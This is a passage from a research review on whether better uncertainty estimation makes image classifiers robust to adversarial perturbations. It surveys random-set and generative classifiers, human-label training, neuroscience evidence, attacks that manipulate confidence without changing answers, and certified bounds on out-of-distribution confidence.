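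### Random-set networks

A network can also represent missing knowledge by assigning probability to sets of classes. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025) proposes a random-set neural network that does this. Suppose it assigns 0.5 to "cat", 0.1 to "dog" and 0.4 to the set containing both. The 0.4 means that the evidence favours one of the two animals without indicating which. The probability of "cat" then lies between 0.5 and 0.9, and the width of this interval, 0.4, measures epistemic uncertainty. To make a single prediction, the network splits the 0.4 equally and gives "cat" 70%. An ordinary softmax network could also give "cat" 70%, but it would not provide the interval.

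Ten classes have 1,013 possible sets of two or more members, so the method selects a small number of them, such as 20, before training. Manchingal claims better robustness and better detection of out-of-distribution inputs than traditional approaches. The thesis uses the one-step gradient attack on MNIST with budgets of up to 0.05, while Carbone and colleagues used 0.1 and Feng and colleagues used 0.3 in their MNIST tests. In the tests by Feng and colleagues, an ordinary network classified about 37% of the digits correctly after one step and 1% after 40. Good results against a single small step therefore do not show that a random-set network would withstand a stronger attack.

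Manchingal also compares confidence on ImageNet-A, which the thesis labels "adversarial". ImageNet-A consists of unaltered natural photographs that people selected because a standard network misclassified them. Lower confidence on these photographs is useful because it shows that a network is less sure about hard cases, but it is not evidence about attacks, in which someone searches for the change that best misleads the network being tested.

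### Classifying with a model of the data

An ordinary classifier learns the probability of each class given the input. A generative classifier learns the reverse, p(x | class), which is how probable a particular input is among the members of a class. Bayes' rule turns this into a prediction:

p(class | x) = p(x | class) × p(class) / p(x)

The logit for each class is the logarithm of the numerator. Softmax discards the overall level of the logits, but in a generative classifier, very low logits for every class indicate that the input does not resemble any of them. The same model can therefore classify an input and indicate how unusual it is, which is close to what the strong form of the claim requires.

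A correct model of the data does not guarantee robustness, however. Suppose cats and dogs are equally common, and the 3,072 pixel values of a picture vary independently around their averages with a standard deviation of 0.25. For each pixel, the averages for cats and dogs differ by 0.02, with cats higher on some pixels and dogs higher on others. A generative classifier that knows these distributions exactly is right on 98.7% of pictures and perfectly calibrated. Bayes' rule gives each pixel a weight of 0.02 / 0.25² = 0.32, and an average cat gets a score of

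3,072 × 0.32 × 0.01 ≈ 9.8

which is 99.99% confidence in "cat". Shifting every pixel by 0.01, or 2.6/255, towards the dog average reduces the score to zero. A shift of 8/255 reduces it to −21, which is near certainty in "dog". The shifted picture also looks like a normal dog to the model. Its log-probability as a dog is only about 3 lower than that of a typical dog, and this value ordinarily varies by about 39 from one picture to the next.

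Neither the classifier's confidence nor the probability of the input reveals the attack, even though the classifier has no epistemic uncertainty. This agrees with Richardson and Weiss's results for optimal image classifiers. Unlike the inputs in the example, neighbouring pixels in real photographs depend strongly on each other, so a change that breaks these dependencies can make a photograph much less probable. Whether generative classifiers are harder to fool therefore depends on how well they learn these dependencies and whether the dependencies matter to the decision.

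In an early test, Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine, a network that learns the joint distribution of digits and their labels. When the attack could change each pixel by up to a quarter of the brightness range, the network misclassified 97.5% of the adversarial digits. They concluded that generative training is not enough by itself, although a different kind of generative model might still resist such attacks.

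Diffusion models are much better models of images. They are trained to predict the random noise that has been added to an image. A diffusion model that also takes a label as input can serve as a classifier. The user adds noise to the picture, has the model predict that noise once for each possible label, and repeats this with many draws of noise. The label with the smallest average error is chosen, because the correct label helps the model separate the object from the noise. The average error stands in for the logarithm of p(x | class), which is too hard to compute directly.

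A diffusion model can also clean an image before an ordinary network classifies it. Arce and colleagues describe this method, called diffusion purification, as related to their own first defence. Diffusion purification is meant to recover one plausible original image instead of averaging over many.

The added noise plausibly helps both methods, because an attack that changes each pixel by 0.03 is small next to noise with a standard deviation of 0.25. But noise alone does not rule out a successful attack, because many small changes in the right directions add up, as in the example with 3,072 pixels, while random noise mostly cancels.

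Both methods are also easy to test badly. They make random choices and run the model many times, so an attacker has to compute the gradient through every step and average it over many draws of noise. An attack that skips either may fail even when adversarial examples are plentiful, as happened in the tests of Bayesian networks. Feng and colleagues recommend increasing the budget until the model breaks, and this check works here too. With a large enough budget, an attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, so accuracy that stays high at every budget is a sign that the attack is not working.

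## Do people and brains show that better uncertainty protects?

People usually recognise a slightly altered photograph easily, and they often know when a picture is ambiguous. If the second ability helps explain the first, a network with human-like uncertainty should be harder to fool. Researchers have tested this directly by training networks on human disagreement. Less direct evidence comes from studies of how brains handle uncertainty and from attempts to fool people and monkeys with adversarial images.

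### Training on human disagreement

Most training sets give each image a single label, which rewards a network for being certain even about ambiguous images. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) replaced these labels with the spread of answers that people give. They paid 2,571 people to sort the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 into its ten classes, 200 images each, and excluded 14 who did badly on obvious images. The remaining 511,400 judgements, about 51 per image, form the CIFAR-10H dataset. About 30% of the images account for most of the disagreement.

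Training on these labels rewards a network for matching the spread of human answers. Peterson and colleagues trained eight convolutional architectures on 9,000 images at a time, once with the human labels and once with a single label per image. They tested the networks on other CIFAR-10 photographs and on ImageNet-Far, a harder set where, for example, zebras count as horses and gazelles as deer.

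| Test images | Accuracy, single labels | Accuracy, human labels | Loss, single labels | Loss, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 83.5% | 84.5% | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet-Far | 49.4% | 51.4% | 2.9 | 1.8 |

Human labels improved the networks' accuracy slightly but reduced their loss substantially. The networks were far less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when they were right.

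In a second experiment, the researchers tested whether any softening of the labels would do as well. They took networks already trained on CIFAR-10 and trained them further with different kinds of label. For one architecture, VGG, the loss measured against human judgements of new images was 0.54 after further training on single labels. It was 0.47 with mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, 0.42 when all images in a class shared its average human label, and 0.34 when each image had its own human label.

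This measure favours networks trained on human judgements. On a separate collection of CIFAR-like photographs with ordinary labels, VGG's loss was 0.49 after training on the human labels for each image and 0.51 after training on class averages. Another architecture, PyramidNet, did slightly better with class averages (0.32 against 0.35). Much of the benefit on new photographs may therefore come from learning that cats generally look more like dogs than like trucks, and less from learning which pictures are ambiguous.

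Peterson and colleagues then attacked the networks with a perturbation budget of 4, presumably on the 0–255 brightness scale. The table gives the results of a one-step attack for some of the architectures and the average across all eight.

| Architecture | Accuracy, single labels | Accuracy, human labels | Loss, single labels | Loss, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet | 24% | 35% | 4.1 | 2.2 |
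| ResNet | 15% | 23% | 6.1 | 3.1 |
| Shake-Shake | 39% | 39% | 4.0 | 2.1 |
| PyramidNet | 22% | 19% | 5.7 | 2.8 |
| Average of eight | 21% | 25% | 5.7 | 2.8 |

Human labels halved the average loss but raised average accuracy by only about four percentage points. Even the lower loss is worse than 2.3, the loss of a classifier that gives every class a probability of 10%.

Against a many-step attack, accuracy fell to 0% with single labels and 1% with human labels. The loss rose more slowly with human labels and soon levelled off, which Peterson and colleagues interpret as a sign that the networks took much more effort to attack. The lower loss shows that the networks were less confident in their errors, some of which may no longer count as adversarial under Gal and Smith's narrow definition, but it does not show that the answers were harder to change. Halving a network's logits, for example,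 would roughly halve the loss on confident errors without correcting any of them.

### Softer labels without human judgements

Label smoothing makes labels less certain without using human judgments. The engineer takes a fixed share of the label's probability, say 10%, and spreads it evenly over all the classes. With ten classes, every picture of a cat is labelled 91% "cat" and 1% each of the others. A sharp photograph and a blurred one get the same label, and "truck" gets as much probability as "dog". This limits the network's confidence, but the smoothed labels contain no information about which pictures are ambiguous.

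With these labels, the training loss is lowest when the logit for "cat" exceeds each of the others by ln(91) = 4.5, so the gap no longer keeps growing. But shrinking or enlarging all the logits does not by itself make a network easier or harder to fool.

Label-smoothed networks can nevertheless look robust, even under many-step gradient attacks. *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) found that adversarial examples made on an ordinary network still fooled them. Those examples were made without the smoothed network's gradients, and their success shows that the gradient attacks had missed changes within the budget that fool the network.

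Defensive distillation takes its soft labels from another network. The engineer trains a first network with its logits divided by a high temperature, then trains a second network at the same temperature, using the first network's output probabilities as labels. The engineer sets the second network's temperature back to 1 before using it. Peterson and colleagues cite this method as evidence that soft labels can support robustness.

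The distilled network seemed robust because, despite its soft training labels, it was extremely confident in use, which hid its weaknesses from gradient attacks. If training at a temperature of 40 produces a gap of 5 between the divided logits, the gap becomes 200 when the temperature returns to 1. That is large enough to make the computed gradient exactly zero, as in the Bayesian networks that Feng and colleagues re-examined. In another paper from 2017, Carlini and Wagner attacked the logits directly and fooled distilled networks as reliably as ordinary ones.

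### Uncertainty at every stage of perception

Human labels affect only the final output of a network, but the brain may represent uncertainty much earlier. In *Representations of uncertainty*, a review of the neuroscience, Koblinger, Fiser and Lengyel (2021) distinguish two ways the brain might represent it. Someone looking for their bicycle at a crowded station after dark needs to know how sure they are of its location. In a task-dependent representation, the brain tracks uncertainty only about that location. In a fully Bayesian representation, it also tracks uncertainty about everything that contributes to the answer, such as colours in the dark, shapes behind other bicycles and the memory of where they left it.

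A simple calculation shows why the earlier stages could matter. Suppose a system first judges whether an animal's ears are pointed and then names the animal. Pointed ears mean "cat" with a probability of 95%, and floppy ears mean "cat" with a probability of 10%. In a certain picture, the ears are pointed with a probability of 55%. If the first stage passes on only its best guess, "pointed", the system gives "cat" 95%. If it passes on the probability, the answer is

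0.55 × 95% + 0.45 × 10% = 57%

An attacker then alters the picture slightly, so that the probability of pointed ears falls to 45%. The first system's probability for "cat" drops from 95% to 10%, making it confident in the wrong answer. The second system's probability drops from 57% to 48%, which is also wrong but shows that the system is unsure.

This protection lasts only while the first stage remains unsure. If the attacker can make floppy ears look 99% certain, the second system gives "cat" just 11%. Real networks also pass continuous values between layers, so they lose less information than a system that passes on only its best guess. Even so, the example illustrates Koblinger and colleagues' conjecture that networks are badly calibrated on adversarial examples because their intermediate layers do not represent uncertainty. They add that networks that are more Bayesian, such as ones with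 dropout, might do better.

Feng and colleagues tested dropout networks and found them no more robust than ordinary ones, but this does not settle the conjecture. Dropout and other approximate Bayesian methods represent uncertainty about the network's weights, while the proposal about the brain concerns uncertainty about the scene, such as whether the ears are pointed. A network could represent either kind of uncertainty without the other.

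According to Koblinger and colleagues, a fully Bayesian representation lets the brain reuse one model of a scene for many tasks, combine several sources of information, choose where to look next and learn without being told the right answer. However, the amount of exact computation it requires generally grows exponentially with the number of unknowns. There is good evidence that people and other animals represent uncertainty about the quantity they have to decide on. Koblinger and colleagues list only two behavioural studies that support the fully Bayesian version, both on reusing one model for many tasks, and conclude that the behavioural evidence is insufficient. They find more support in recordings from the early visual cortex, but describe most of the neural data as circumstantial.

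### Models that learn to be uncertain

Govindarajan, Alavilli and McDermott (2025), in *Task-optimized models of sensory uncertainty reproduce human confidence judgments*, found that human confidence can be quite accurate. They trained a network to locate natural sounds in simulated rooms and to output a probability distribution over directions. In the simplest case, the distribution is a bell curve with a mean and a standard deviation σ, and apart from a constant the loss is

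ln σ + error² / (2σ²)

If the network is typically wrong by 10 degrees, the loss is 3.61 for a σ of 5, 2.80 for a σ of 10 and 3.12 for a σ of 20. The loss is lowest when σ matches the typical error, so it penalises both overconfidence and underconfidence.

The researchers then asked people to locate tones and bursts of noise and to bet between 1 and 5 cents on each answer. They converted the spread of the network's distribution into bets on the same scale. People bet less on pure tones, which are hard to locate, than on noise with many frequencies. Across sounds and positions, human and model bets correlated at 0.94. Human confidence also tracked the model's in judgements of pitch.

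These results suggest that people's confidence reflects how uncertain their perception is, at least in hearing. They don't show where in the brain the uncertainty arises, because a system that estimates it only at the last stage could place the same bets. Govindarajan and colleagues also used ordinary sounds, not sounds an attacker had altered to cause errors.

The model was trained to output its uncertainty. Earlier work had suggested that networks learn to represent uncertainty internally even without such training, because a good estimate depends on it. Kalburge and Lengyel dispute this in *When sufficiency is insufficient* (2025). They trained small networks on three tasks for which they could calculate the correct probabilities. In one task, the network had to estimate a hidden quantity from the responses of two groups of 50 simulated neurons. The strength of each group's response varied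 from trial to trial, so the best estimate gave more weight to the more reliable group.

To see what the networks had learned, Kalburge and Lengyel trained one decoder to recover the correct probabilities from the hidden layer and another to recover the original input. A network that merely copied its input into the hidden layer would pass the first test, because the decoder could calculate the probabilities itself. Their strict definition therefore also requires the hidden layer to discard whatever the probabilities don't depend on, so that the second decoder can't recover the input.

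On the two tasks without a time sequence, the networks gave good estimates, and the first decoder could recover the probabilities fairly well. But the networks mostly kept as much of the input as the copying network did. On the third task, which was to follow a changing quantity through noisy measurements, the networks discarded some of the input, but the probabilities became harder to recover as training went on. This happened even with only five hidden units, too few to store the measurements needed to reconstruct the probabilities.

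Kalburge and Lengyel also tried a looser definition, under which a layer may keep extra information as long as a linear decoder can read off the probabilities. The networks did not consistently meet this definition either. This is compatible with the result of Govindarajan and colleagues, because their network had to output a distribution, while these networks had all learned to output a single best estimate. It suggests that networks don't reliably develop an internal representation of uncertainty just by becoming accurate. Whether the same holds for large image classifiers is unknown, because the correct probabilities for photographs are unknown.

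Kalburge and Lengyel write that networks acting on correct probabilities would be robust to adversarial changes because they would ignore irrelevant variation. They do not test this claim, which holds only if the attacker's changes are irrelevant. The generative classifier in the earlier example knew the exact distribution of every pixel, so its probabilities were correct. A small attack still succeeded because each altered pixel was weak but genuine evidence.

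### How robust are monkey neurons?

The argument from biology assumes that brains withstand the attacks that fool networks. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, tested this in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the visual pathway that recognises objects. Electrodes there recorded from 21 sites. For each site, the researchers looked for the change to an image that would alter the response the most, and defined

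sensitivity = average largest change in response / standard deviation of the response across unaltered images

A sensitivity of 1 means the worst small change moves the response about as much as it typically varies between photographs. The same formula works for a unit in a network.

Nobody can calculate gradients through a monkey's brain, so Guo, Lee and colleagues fitted an adversarially trained network to the recordings and used its gradients to alter photographs. They showed the monkey the original and altered versions, retrained the model on the new responses, and repeated the process over six days. From the second day to the sixth, the response to the smallest changes grew 2.7 times. The final figures are lower bounds, since a better model would probably have produced more effective changes.

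They measured the size of a change by its Euclidean length, with pixel values between 0 and 1. For images of this size, a length of 1 is equivalent to changing every value by about 0.7/255. At this length, people judging whether two images were identical were right only 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Units in an ordinary 50-layer residual network were about ten times as sensitive as the monkey's sites, as one would expect if biology were more robust. But units in two adversarially trained networks were slightly less sensitive than the sites, even though the attacks on the networks used exact gradients. All the recorded sites were vulnerable. On average, a change of length 4.0, or about 2.6/255 per value, made a site respond to an image from its least preferred category as strongly as to images from its favourite one. A change of length 10, or about 6.6/255 per value, raised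 the response to such images to 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for images from the favourite categories.

Adversarially trained networks have no separate measure of uncertainty, so a network does not need one to match the robustness of these neurons. However, the study covers only one animal, and each attack targeted a single site. Recognising an object involves many neurons, so a change that strongly affects one of them might hardly affect the decision.

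### Small changes that bias people

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, tested how altered photographs affect people's decisions. In the first experiment, participants briefly saw an altered photograph and chose between its true class and the class the attack targeted. For comparison, they also saw photographs with the same perturbation turned upside down, which has little effect on networks. In the next three experiments, they viewed two altered versions of one photograph for as long as they liked and picked the one that looked more like a cat, for example.

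| Experiment | Budget (of 255) | Participants | What the researchers compared | Effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 38 | Attack against upside-down perturbation, seen briefly | 4 to 9 points more errors |
| 2 | 2 to 16 | 389 | Attack towards the true class against attack away from it | 3 to 5 points above chance |
| 3 | 2 to 16 | 396 | Attack towards another class against mirrored perturbation | 5 to 7 points above chance |
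| 4 | 2 to 16 | 389 | Attacks towards two different wrong classes | 5 to 7 points above chance |

The first experiment is the least convincing, because a budget of 32 is large and the changes may have hidden parts of the object. Guo, Lee and colleagues criticize an earlier human experiment that used the same budget. They argue that a budget this large makes it possible to fool people by pasting in another object, without any model of vision.

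The fourth experiment gives stronger evidence. In some trials, participants chose which of two images looked more like one wrong class. In others, they saw the same pair and chose which looked more like another wrong class. Their choices changed with the question, so they were not simply picking the clearer or less distorted image. Even when the question was odd, such as which of two pictures of an omelette looks more like a cat, their answers leaned in the direction that the networks predicted.

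Even a budget of 2 produced a small but reliable effect in the second, third and fourth experiments. The average bias was about a fifth of the standard deviation between participants. In the fourth experiment, people at this budget chose the image that the attack favoured in 52% of cases, while a network that the attack had not been designed for did so in 85.3%. When people had to classify a single altered image, they made few errors even at a budget of 16.

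People are therefore much more robust than ordinary networks, but not immune. The experiments probably understate how far an attacker could bias human choices, because the researchers designed the perturbations to fool networks. An attack based on a good model of human vision might bias them more, as the repeated rounds with the monkey suggest.

In a fifth experiment, people chose adversarial images made with self-attention networks, which rely more on shape, over those made with convolutional networks 10 to 13 percentage points more often than chance. The preferred perturbations tended to follow the edges of objects. Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are sensitive to some of the same subtle statistical patterns in natural images. This supports Ilyas and colleagues' account that adversarial changes carry real information about the class, and suggests that people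 give this information much less weight than networks do.

### The case for copying the brain

Veerabadran and colleagues suggest four reasons why people are less affected than networks. People learn from richer experience than collections of photographs, and they use vision for many tasks besides naming objects. They also perceive scenes as separate objects in three dimensions, and the visual cortex has many feedback connections that standard image classifiers lack. For each reason, the paper cites studies in which a similar change made networks more robust. Better uncertainty is not among the four. It could still contribute, but comparing people with networks can't isolate its effect, because the two differ in all these ways at once.

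To isolate the effect of uncertainty, researchers would have to compare systems that differ only in how they represent it, and test each with attacks designed for that system. Peterson and colleagues came closest because they varied only the labels, but the many-step attack defeated both versions.

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a roadmap for applying neuroscience to AI safety, makes a broader argument that doesn't depend on uncertainty being the cause of robustness. It attributes people's ability to cope well with unfamiliar conditions to the brain's architecture and the way it learns. Among other approaches, it proposes building more robust artificial senses by imitating data from brains. If this worked, a network could gain the brain's robustness before anyone understood what caused it.

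Some evidence links robustness to similarity with the brain. Dapello and colleagues (2020) made image classifiers more robust by putting a simulation of the primary visual cortex in front of them. Guo, Lee and colleagues compared many networks as models of monkey neurons, and the best was a network made robust by adversarial training.

But their main result also implies that a network that perfectly copied these neurons would be no more robust at that stage than adversarially trained networks already are. Guo, Lee and colleagues suggest that a later brain area, or many neurons acting together, may correct the neurons' errors, which would explain why monkeys and people seem so much harder to fool than the neurons. They also consider the possibility that primates' object recognition is less robust than it seems. If such a correction exists, a network would have to copy it too, and nobody yet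 knows whether it uses uncertainty.

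## Can confidence be attacked while the answer stays the same?

The attacks described so far mostly tried to change a network's answer, and some also tried to keep its uncertainty low. An attacker can instead change only the confidence and leave every answer the same. People who review uncertain cases, and programs that decline them, rely on confidence to find errors, so such an attack can do serious harm without lowering the network's accuracy.

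### Confidence depends on the pixels too

A network computes its confidence from the same pixels as its answer, so small changes to the pixels can alter either one. They can also alter other measures of uncertainty, such as entropy, disagreement within an ensemble and the total concentration of a Dirichlet output. Changing confidence often takes a smaller perturbation than changing the answer, because the attacker doesn't have to push the input across the boundary between classes.

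In the earlier linear classifier with 3,072 pixel values, changing each value by about 3.3/255 brought a score of +2 down to zero. Suppose this classifier gives +2 (88% "cat") to a picture of a cat and +0.3 (57% "cat") to a picture of a dog. Changing each value by 1.5/255 can lower the cat picture's score to +1.1 and raise the dog picture's to +1.2. Both answers are still "cat", but the classifier is now more confident in the wrong one (77%) than in the right one (75%).

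Now suppose a network classifies four pictures, gets one wrong, and may decline the one it is least confident about.

| Picture | Answer | Confidence before the attack | Confidence after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Right | 95% | 70% |
| Fox | Right | 90% | 65% |
| Dog | Right | 80% | 60% |
| Another dog | Wrong ("cat") | 60% | 85% |

Accuracy is 75% before and after the attack. Before the attack, declining the least confident answer removes the only error. Afterward, the network declines a correct answer, and one of the three remaining answers is wrong. Average confidence falls from 81% to 70%, which is slightly closer to the accuracy of 75%, so a monitor that only compares average confidence with accuracy would not detect the attack.

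### False certainty and false doubt

The attack in this example creates false certainty about the wrong answer and false doubt about the right ones. Ledda, Angioni and colleagues treat these as separate attacks in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023). False certainty hides unreliable answers, while false doubt adds work for human reviewers, or leads them to disregard the system, by making reliable answers look unreliable.

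Suppose a hospital's network classifies 1,000 scans and gets 50 wrong. It flags 100 scans as uncertain, including 40 of the errors, and a doctor reads those 100 and corrects the 40. If an attacker raises the network's confidence on those 40 so that they aren't flagged, the doctor doesn't see them, and all 50 errors go through instead of 10.

If the attacker instead creates false doubt about 300 correctly classified scans, the doctor's queue grows from 100 to 400. The doctor then needs four times as long to read them all and still finds only 40 errors. If the doctor has time for only 100 scans, picked at random from the queue, they find about 10 errors and 40 go undetected. False doubt can therefore also let errors through, and the attacker hardly needs to know which answers are wrong, because most are right.

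### Reversing the order of confidence

*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) tested an attack that lowers a network's confidence in its right answers and raises it in its wrong ones, without changing any answer. To measure the damage, the network declines to give its least confident answers, and the error rate among the rest is averaged over all levels of coverage. In the four-picture example, the attack raises this average from 6% to 52%.

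The table gives the same measure for two networks trained on ImageNet, under white-box attacks with three perturbation budgets. The last two columns are calculated from each network's accuracy. Declining at random leaves the error rate unchanged, and the worst possible order puts every error ahead of every right answer.

| Network | No attack | 0.013/255 | 0.13/255 | 1.3/255 | Random order | Worst order |
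|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 7.0% | 8.6% | 26.9% | 55.5% | 24.0% | 58.2% |
| EfficientNetB0 | 6.9% | 8.1% | 29.2% | 55.3% | 22.3% | 55.8% |

With a budget of 0.13/255, confidence was already a worse guide than chance. With 1.3/255, ranking the answers by confidence put them in close to the worst possible order, and EfficientNetB0 got almost all of its most confident 20% of answers wrong. ResNet50's accuracy stayed at 76.01% throughout. The two smaller budgets are below one step of the 0–255 brightness scale, so an attacker could not use them directly if the picture had to be saved as an ordinary image file, which stores only whole steps.

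Galil and El-Yaniv also tested attackers who did not have the target network's weights. These attackers designed their changes on other networks instead. For the single networks below, they used ten ResNet50s.

| Source of the confidence | No attack | 1.3/255 | 13/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet50 | 7.0% | 43.7% | 45.7% |
| Five ResNet50s, attack designed on other ResNet50s | 6.4% | 27.9% | 38.1% |
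| Five ResNet50s, attack designed on other architectures | 6.4% | 18.2% | 29.1% |
| One VGG16 | 8.1% | 20.8% | 29.8% |
| VGG16 with Monte Carlo dropout, 30 runs | 8.6% | 18.9% | 26.1% |

An ensemble resisted the attack better than a single network, and larger ensembles did better than smaller ones. Even so, a white-box attack with a budget of 1.3/255 raised an ensemble's average error rate about eightfold. Dropout helped only slightly, and running the network 30 times instead of 10 made no clear difference. According to Galil and El-Yaniv, standard adversarial training did not protect significantly either.

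The attack also worked on SelectiveNet, which has a separate output trained to decide which inputs to decline. On CIFAR-10, a SelectiveNet built on ResNet18 answered 64.8% of the images and got 0.12% of those wrong. Under attack, it answered the same share but got up to 7.96% of them wrong. Those errors make up about 5.2% of all the images, which is also the network's total error rate, so nearly all its errors were now among the answers it gave. A user who accepted its prediction on every image would have seen a lower error rate, 5.2% instead of 7.96%.

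The attacker has to know each image's true label, or have a model that predicts it well, to choose whether to raise or lower confidence. Galil and El-Yaniv regard this as a weakness for large-scale attacks, but note that some attackers don't need the true label. Their example is a lender that grants loans only when its model is very confident that the applicant will repay. Someone who wants to bankrupt the lender could raise the model's confidence in every approval and lower it in every refusal. Monitoring accuracy alone would not detect this attack.

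### Lowering uncertainty everywhere

Ledda and colleagues also attacked networks without using true labels, lowering the reported uncertainty whether the answer was right or wrong. This may leave the ranking of answers by confidence unchanged, but it defeats a fixed threshold. If every confidence in the four-picture example rose above 90%, a rule to decline answers below 75% would accept the wrong answer.

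They attacked residual networks on CIFAR-10, both networks with Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles of five, using perturbation budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. Two of their attacks minimised uncertainty without reducing accuracy. At 8/255, the variance between ensemble members fell to around 0.000001, compared with around 0.0001 between runs of a network trained with dropout.

In another test, they mixed 600 CIFAR-10 images with 900 unfamiliar ones from CIFAR-100. Without an attack, declining the most uncertain images removed mostly unfamiliar ones. As the attack budget grew, this stopped working, and the networks eventually declined familiar images before unfamiliar ones.

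Ledda and colleagues found ensembles the least robust of the methods they compared. This seems to contradict Galil and El-Yaniv, but the two papers measured different things. Galil and El-Yaniv measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones on ImageNet, while Ledda and colleagues focused on uncertainty itself and on unfamiliar images. An attacker may also find it easier to make five fixed networks agree than the many random variants that dropout produces. Ledda and colleagues suggest that a larger ensemble would be more robust, as Galil and El-Yaniv found.

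They also attacked a network that labels every pixel of a photograph, with a budget of 2/255. Normally its uncertainty is high along the edges of objects and where it has missed an object, so a person knows where to check for mistakes. Pushing the whole picture towards the label "background" lowered the uncertainty at every pixel. This attack changes some labels, but it also removes the warning that would lead someone to check them.

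If a network outputs a Dirichlet distribution, an attacker could in principle change its epistemic uncertainty without changing even the predicted probabilities. For example, raising the concentrations for "cat" and "dog" from 1 each to 50 each would make the network treat an unfamiliar picture as a familiar but ambiguous one.

In *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (2020), Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues studied four models of this type, including a Prior Network. They designed attacks that make the models confident about unfamiliar inputs and unsure about familiar ones, and concluded that models with standard training do not robustly tell the two apart.

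They also found that attacks aimed only at the answer could damage the uncertainty estimates. In one example, altered pictures of a frog were classified as "deer" or "bird" with a total concentration similar to or higher than the original's. On CIFAR-10, they measured how well certainty identified right answers, with 100 as a perfect score. The four models scored between 92.9 and 98.7 without an attack. After changes with a Euclidean length of 0.5, or about 2.3/255 per value if pixels run from 0 to 1, the models scored between 7.8 and 37.6, with the Prior Network highest. Part of this drop is probably due to the lower accuracy itself, because this kind of score tends to fall when fewer answers are right, whatever happens to the uncertainty.

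### Raising doubt about familiar inputs

How easily an attacker can create false doubt depends partly on how much of the model's uncertainty comes from a lack of data. Take a linear model with two unrelated features, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and noise of variance 1. After n training examples, the variance of a prediction is roughly

1 + (distance of the input from the centre of the data)² / n

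To raise this variance to 4, an attacker has to move an input to a distance of about 55 with 1,000 training examples, but only about 5.5 with 10. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) found a similar pattern in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*. Attacks of this kind were generally ineffective when there was plenty of data. With 10 examples, the attack raised uncertainty by moving most inputs away from the training data, though it fell short of its target at the point they examined closely. The attack also worked with 1,000 examples when the two features had a correlation of about 0.98, because the data then contain little information about inputs that depart from that correlation.

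Low confidence on such an altered input is justified, because the model has learned less about inputs of that kind. The low confidence is wrong only for the original input, so even perfect uncertainty estimates would not prevent this kind of attack.

Arce and colleagues then attacked a small Bayesian network for handwritten digits, with two hidden layers of ten units each, trained with variational inference. Before the attack, its predictive entropy was low for MNIST digits and higher for notMNIST, which contains images of the letters A to J. The attacks raised the entropy of digits and lowered that of letters. A change with a Euclidean length of 0.5, or about 4.6/255 per pixel for pixel values from 0 to 1, nearly removed the difference between the two groups. Before the attack, accuracy was high when only the least uncertain images from an even mix of digits and letters were kept. The attack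 sharply reduced that accuracy at every uncertainty threshold.

It was easier to make the network more uncertain about digits than less uncertain about letters. The network is tiny, so the effect may differ in size in larger networks, but Galil and El-Yaniv's results on ImageNet show that larger networks are vulnerable too.

In graph neural networks, lowering confidence proved harder. These networks use the links in a graph to classify its nodes, such as bank accounts linked by transactions. In *The Confidence Trap*, Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let an attacker add or remove up to five links to the target node, provided its predicted class stayed the same. A simple attack easily pushed confidence close to 100%, but when it was used to lower confidence, changing a single link was often enough to change the answer. The researchers therefore designed a stronger attack that avoids changing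 the answer.

In one comparison, the stronger attack lowered confidence by an average of 36 percentage points. Random changes to the node's links lowered it by 24 points. Much of the effect therefore comes from the network's general sensitivity to changes in a node's links. The table gives the expected calibration error on PubMed, a graph of medical papers linked by citations, after calibration by different methods.

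| Calibration method | No attack | Attack raises confidence | Attack lowers confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 5.5% | 6.2% | 13.5% |
| One factor per class | 4.2% | 7.5% | 14.5% |
| Full matrix | 1.0% | 4.2% | 13.5% |
| CaGCN (shares confidence between linked nodes) | 13.0% | 8.8% | 15.2% |
| DCGC (adjusts the weights of links) | 5.5% | 4.5% | 6.5% |

A simpler version of the attack that lowers confidence had reached only 7.4% with temperature scaling. DCGC was the most resistant method here. The attack that raises confidence increased calibration error in only 13 of the 20 combinations of dataset and method that Dang and colleagues report, although they describe it as consistently effective.

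Some of these exceptions are unsurprising, because an accurate network can already be underconfident. With three classes and 90% accuracy, raising every confidence to 100% gives a calibration error of only 10%, while lowering it to one third gives 57%. Dang and colleagues claim to prove that more accurate networks are more vulnerable to both attacks. This seems wrong for false certainty, because their formula assigns an error of 67% to a three-class network that is always right and always certain, even though such a network is perfectly calibrated.

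### Proven limits on confidence

A defender can try to prove that no small change will make a network confident about an unfamiliar input. Hein and colleagues had trained networks to be unsure about noise images and all images close to them, but they checked this by searching for confident points, which can miss some. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, instead calculate an upper limit on confidence that holds for every image within the perturbation budget, and train the network to lower this limit.

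The calculation, called interval bound propagation, tracks the lowest and highest value that each unit could take. Suppose a unit doubles one input and subtracts another, and both inputs are 0.5 but may change by up to 0.1. Its output then lies between 2 × 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.2 and 2 × 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.8. If this output is the logit for "cat", and the logit for "dog" lies between 0.1 and 0.6, then "cat" can lead by at most 0.7 and "dog" by at most 0.4. Confidence therefore cannot exceed 67%. The true maximum may be lower, because the extreme values might not be reachable together.

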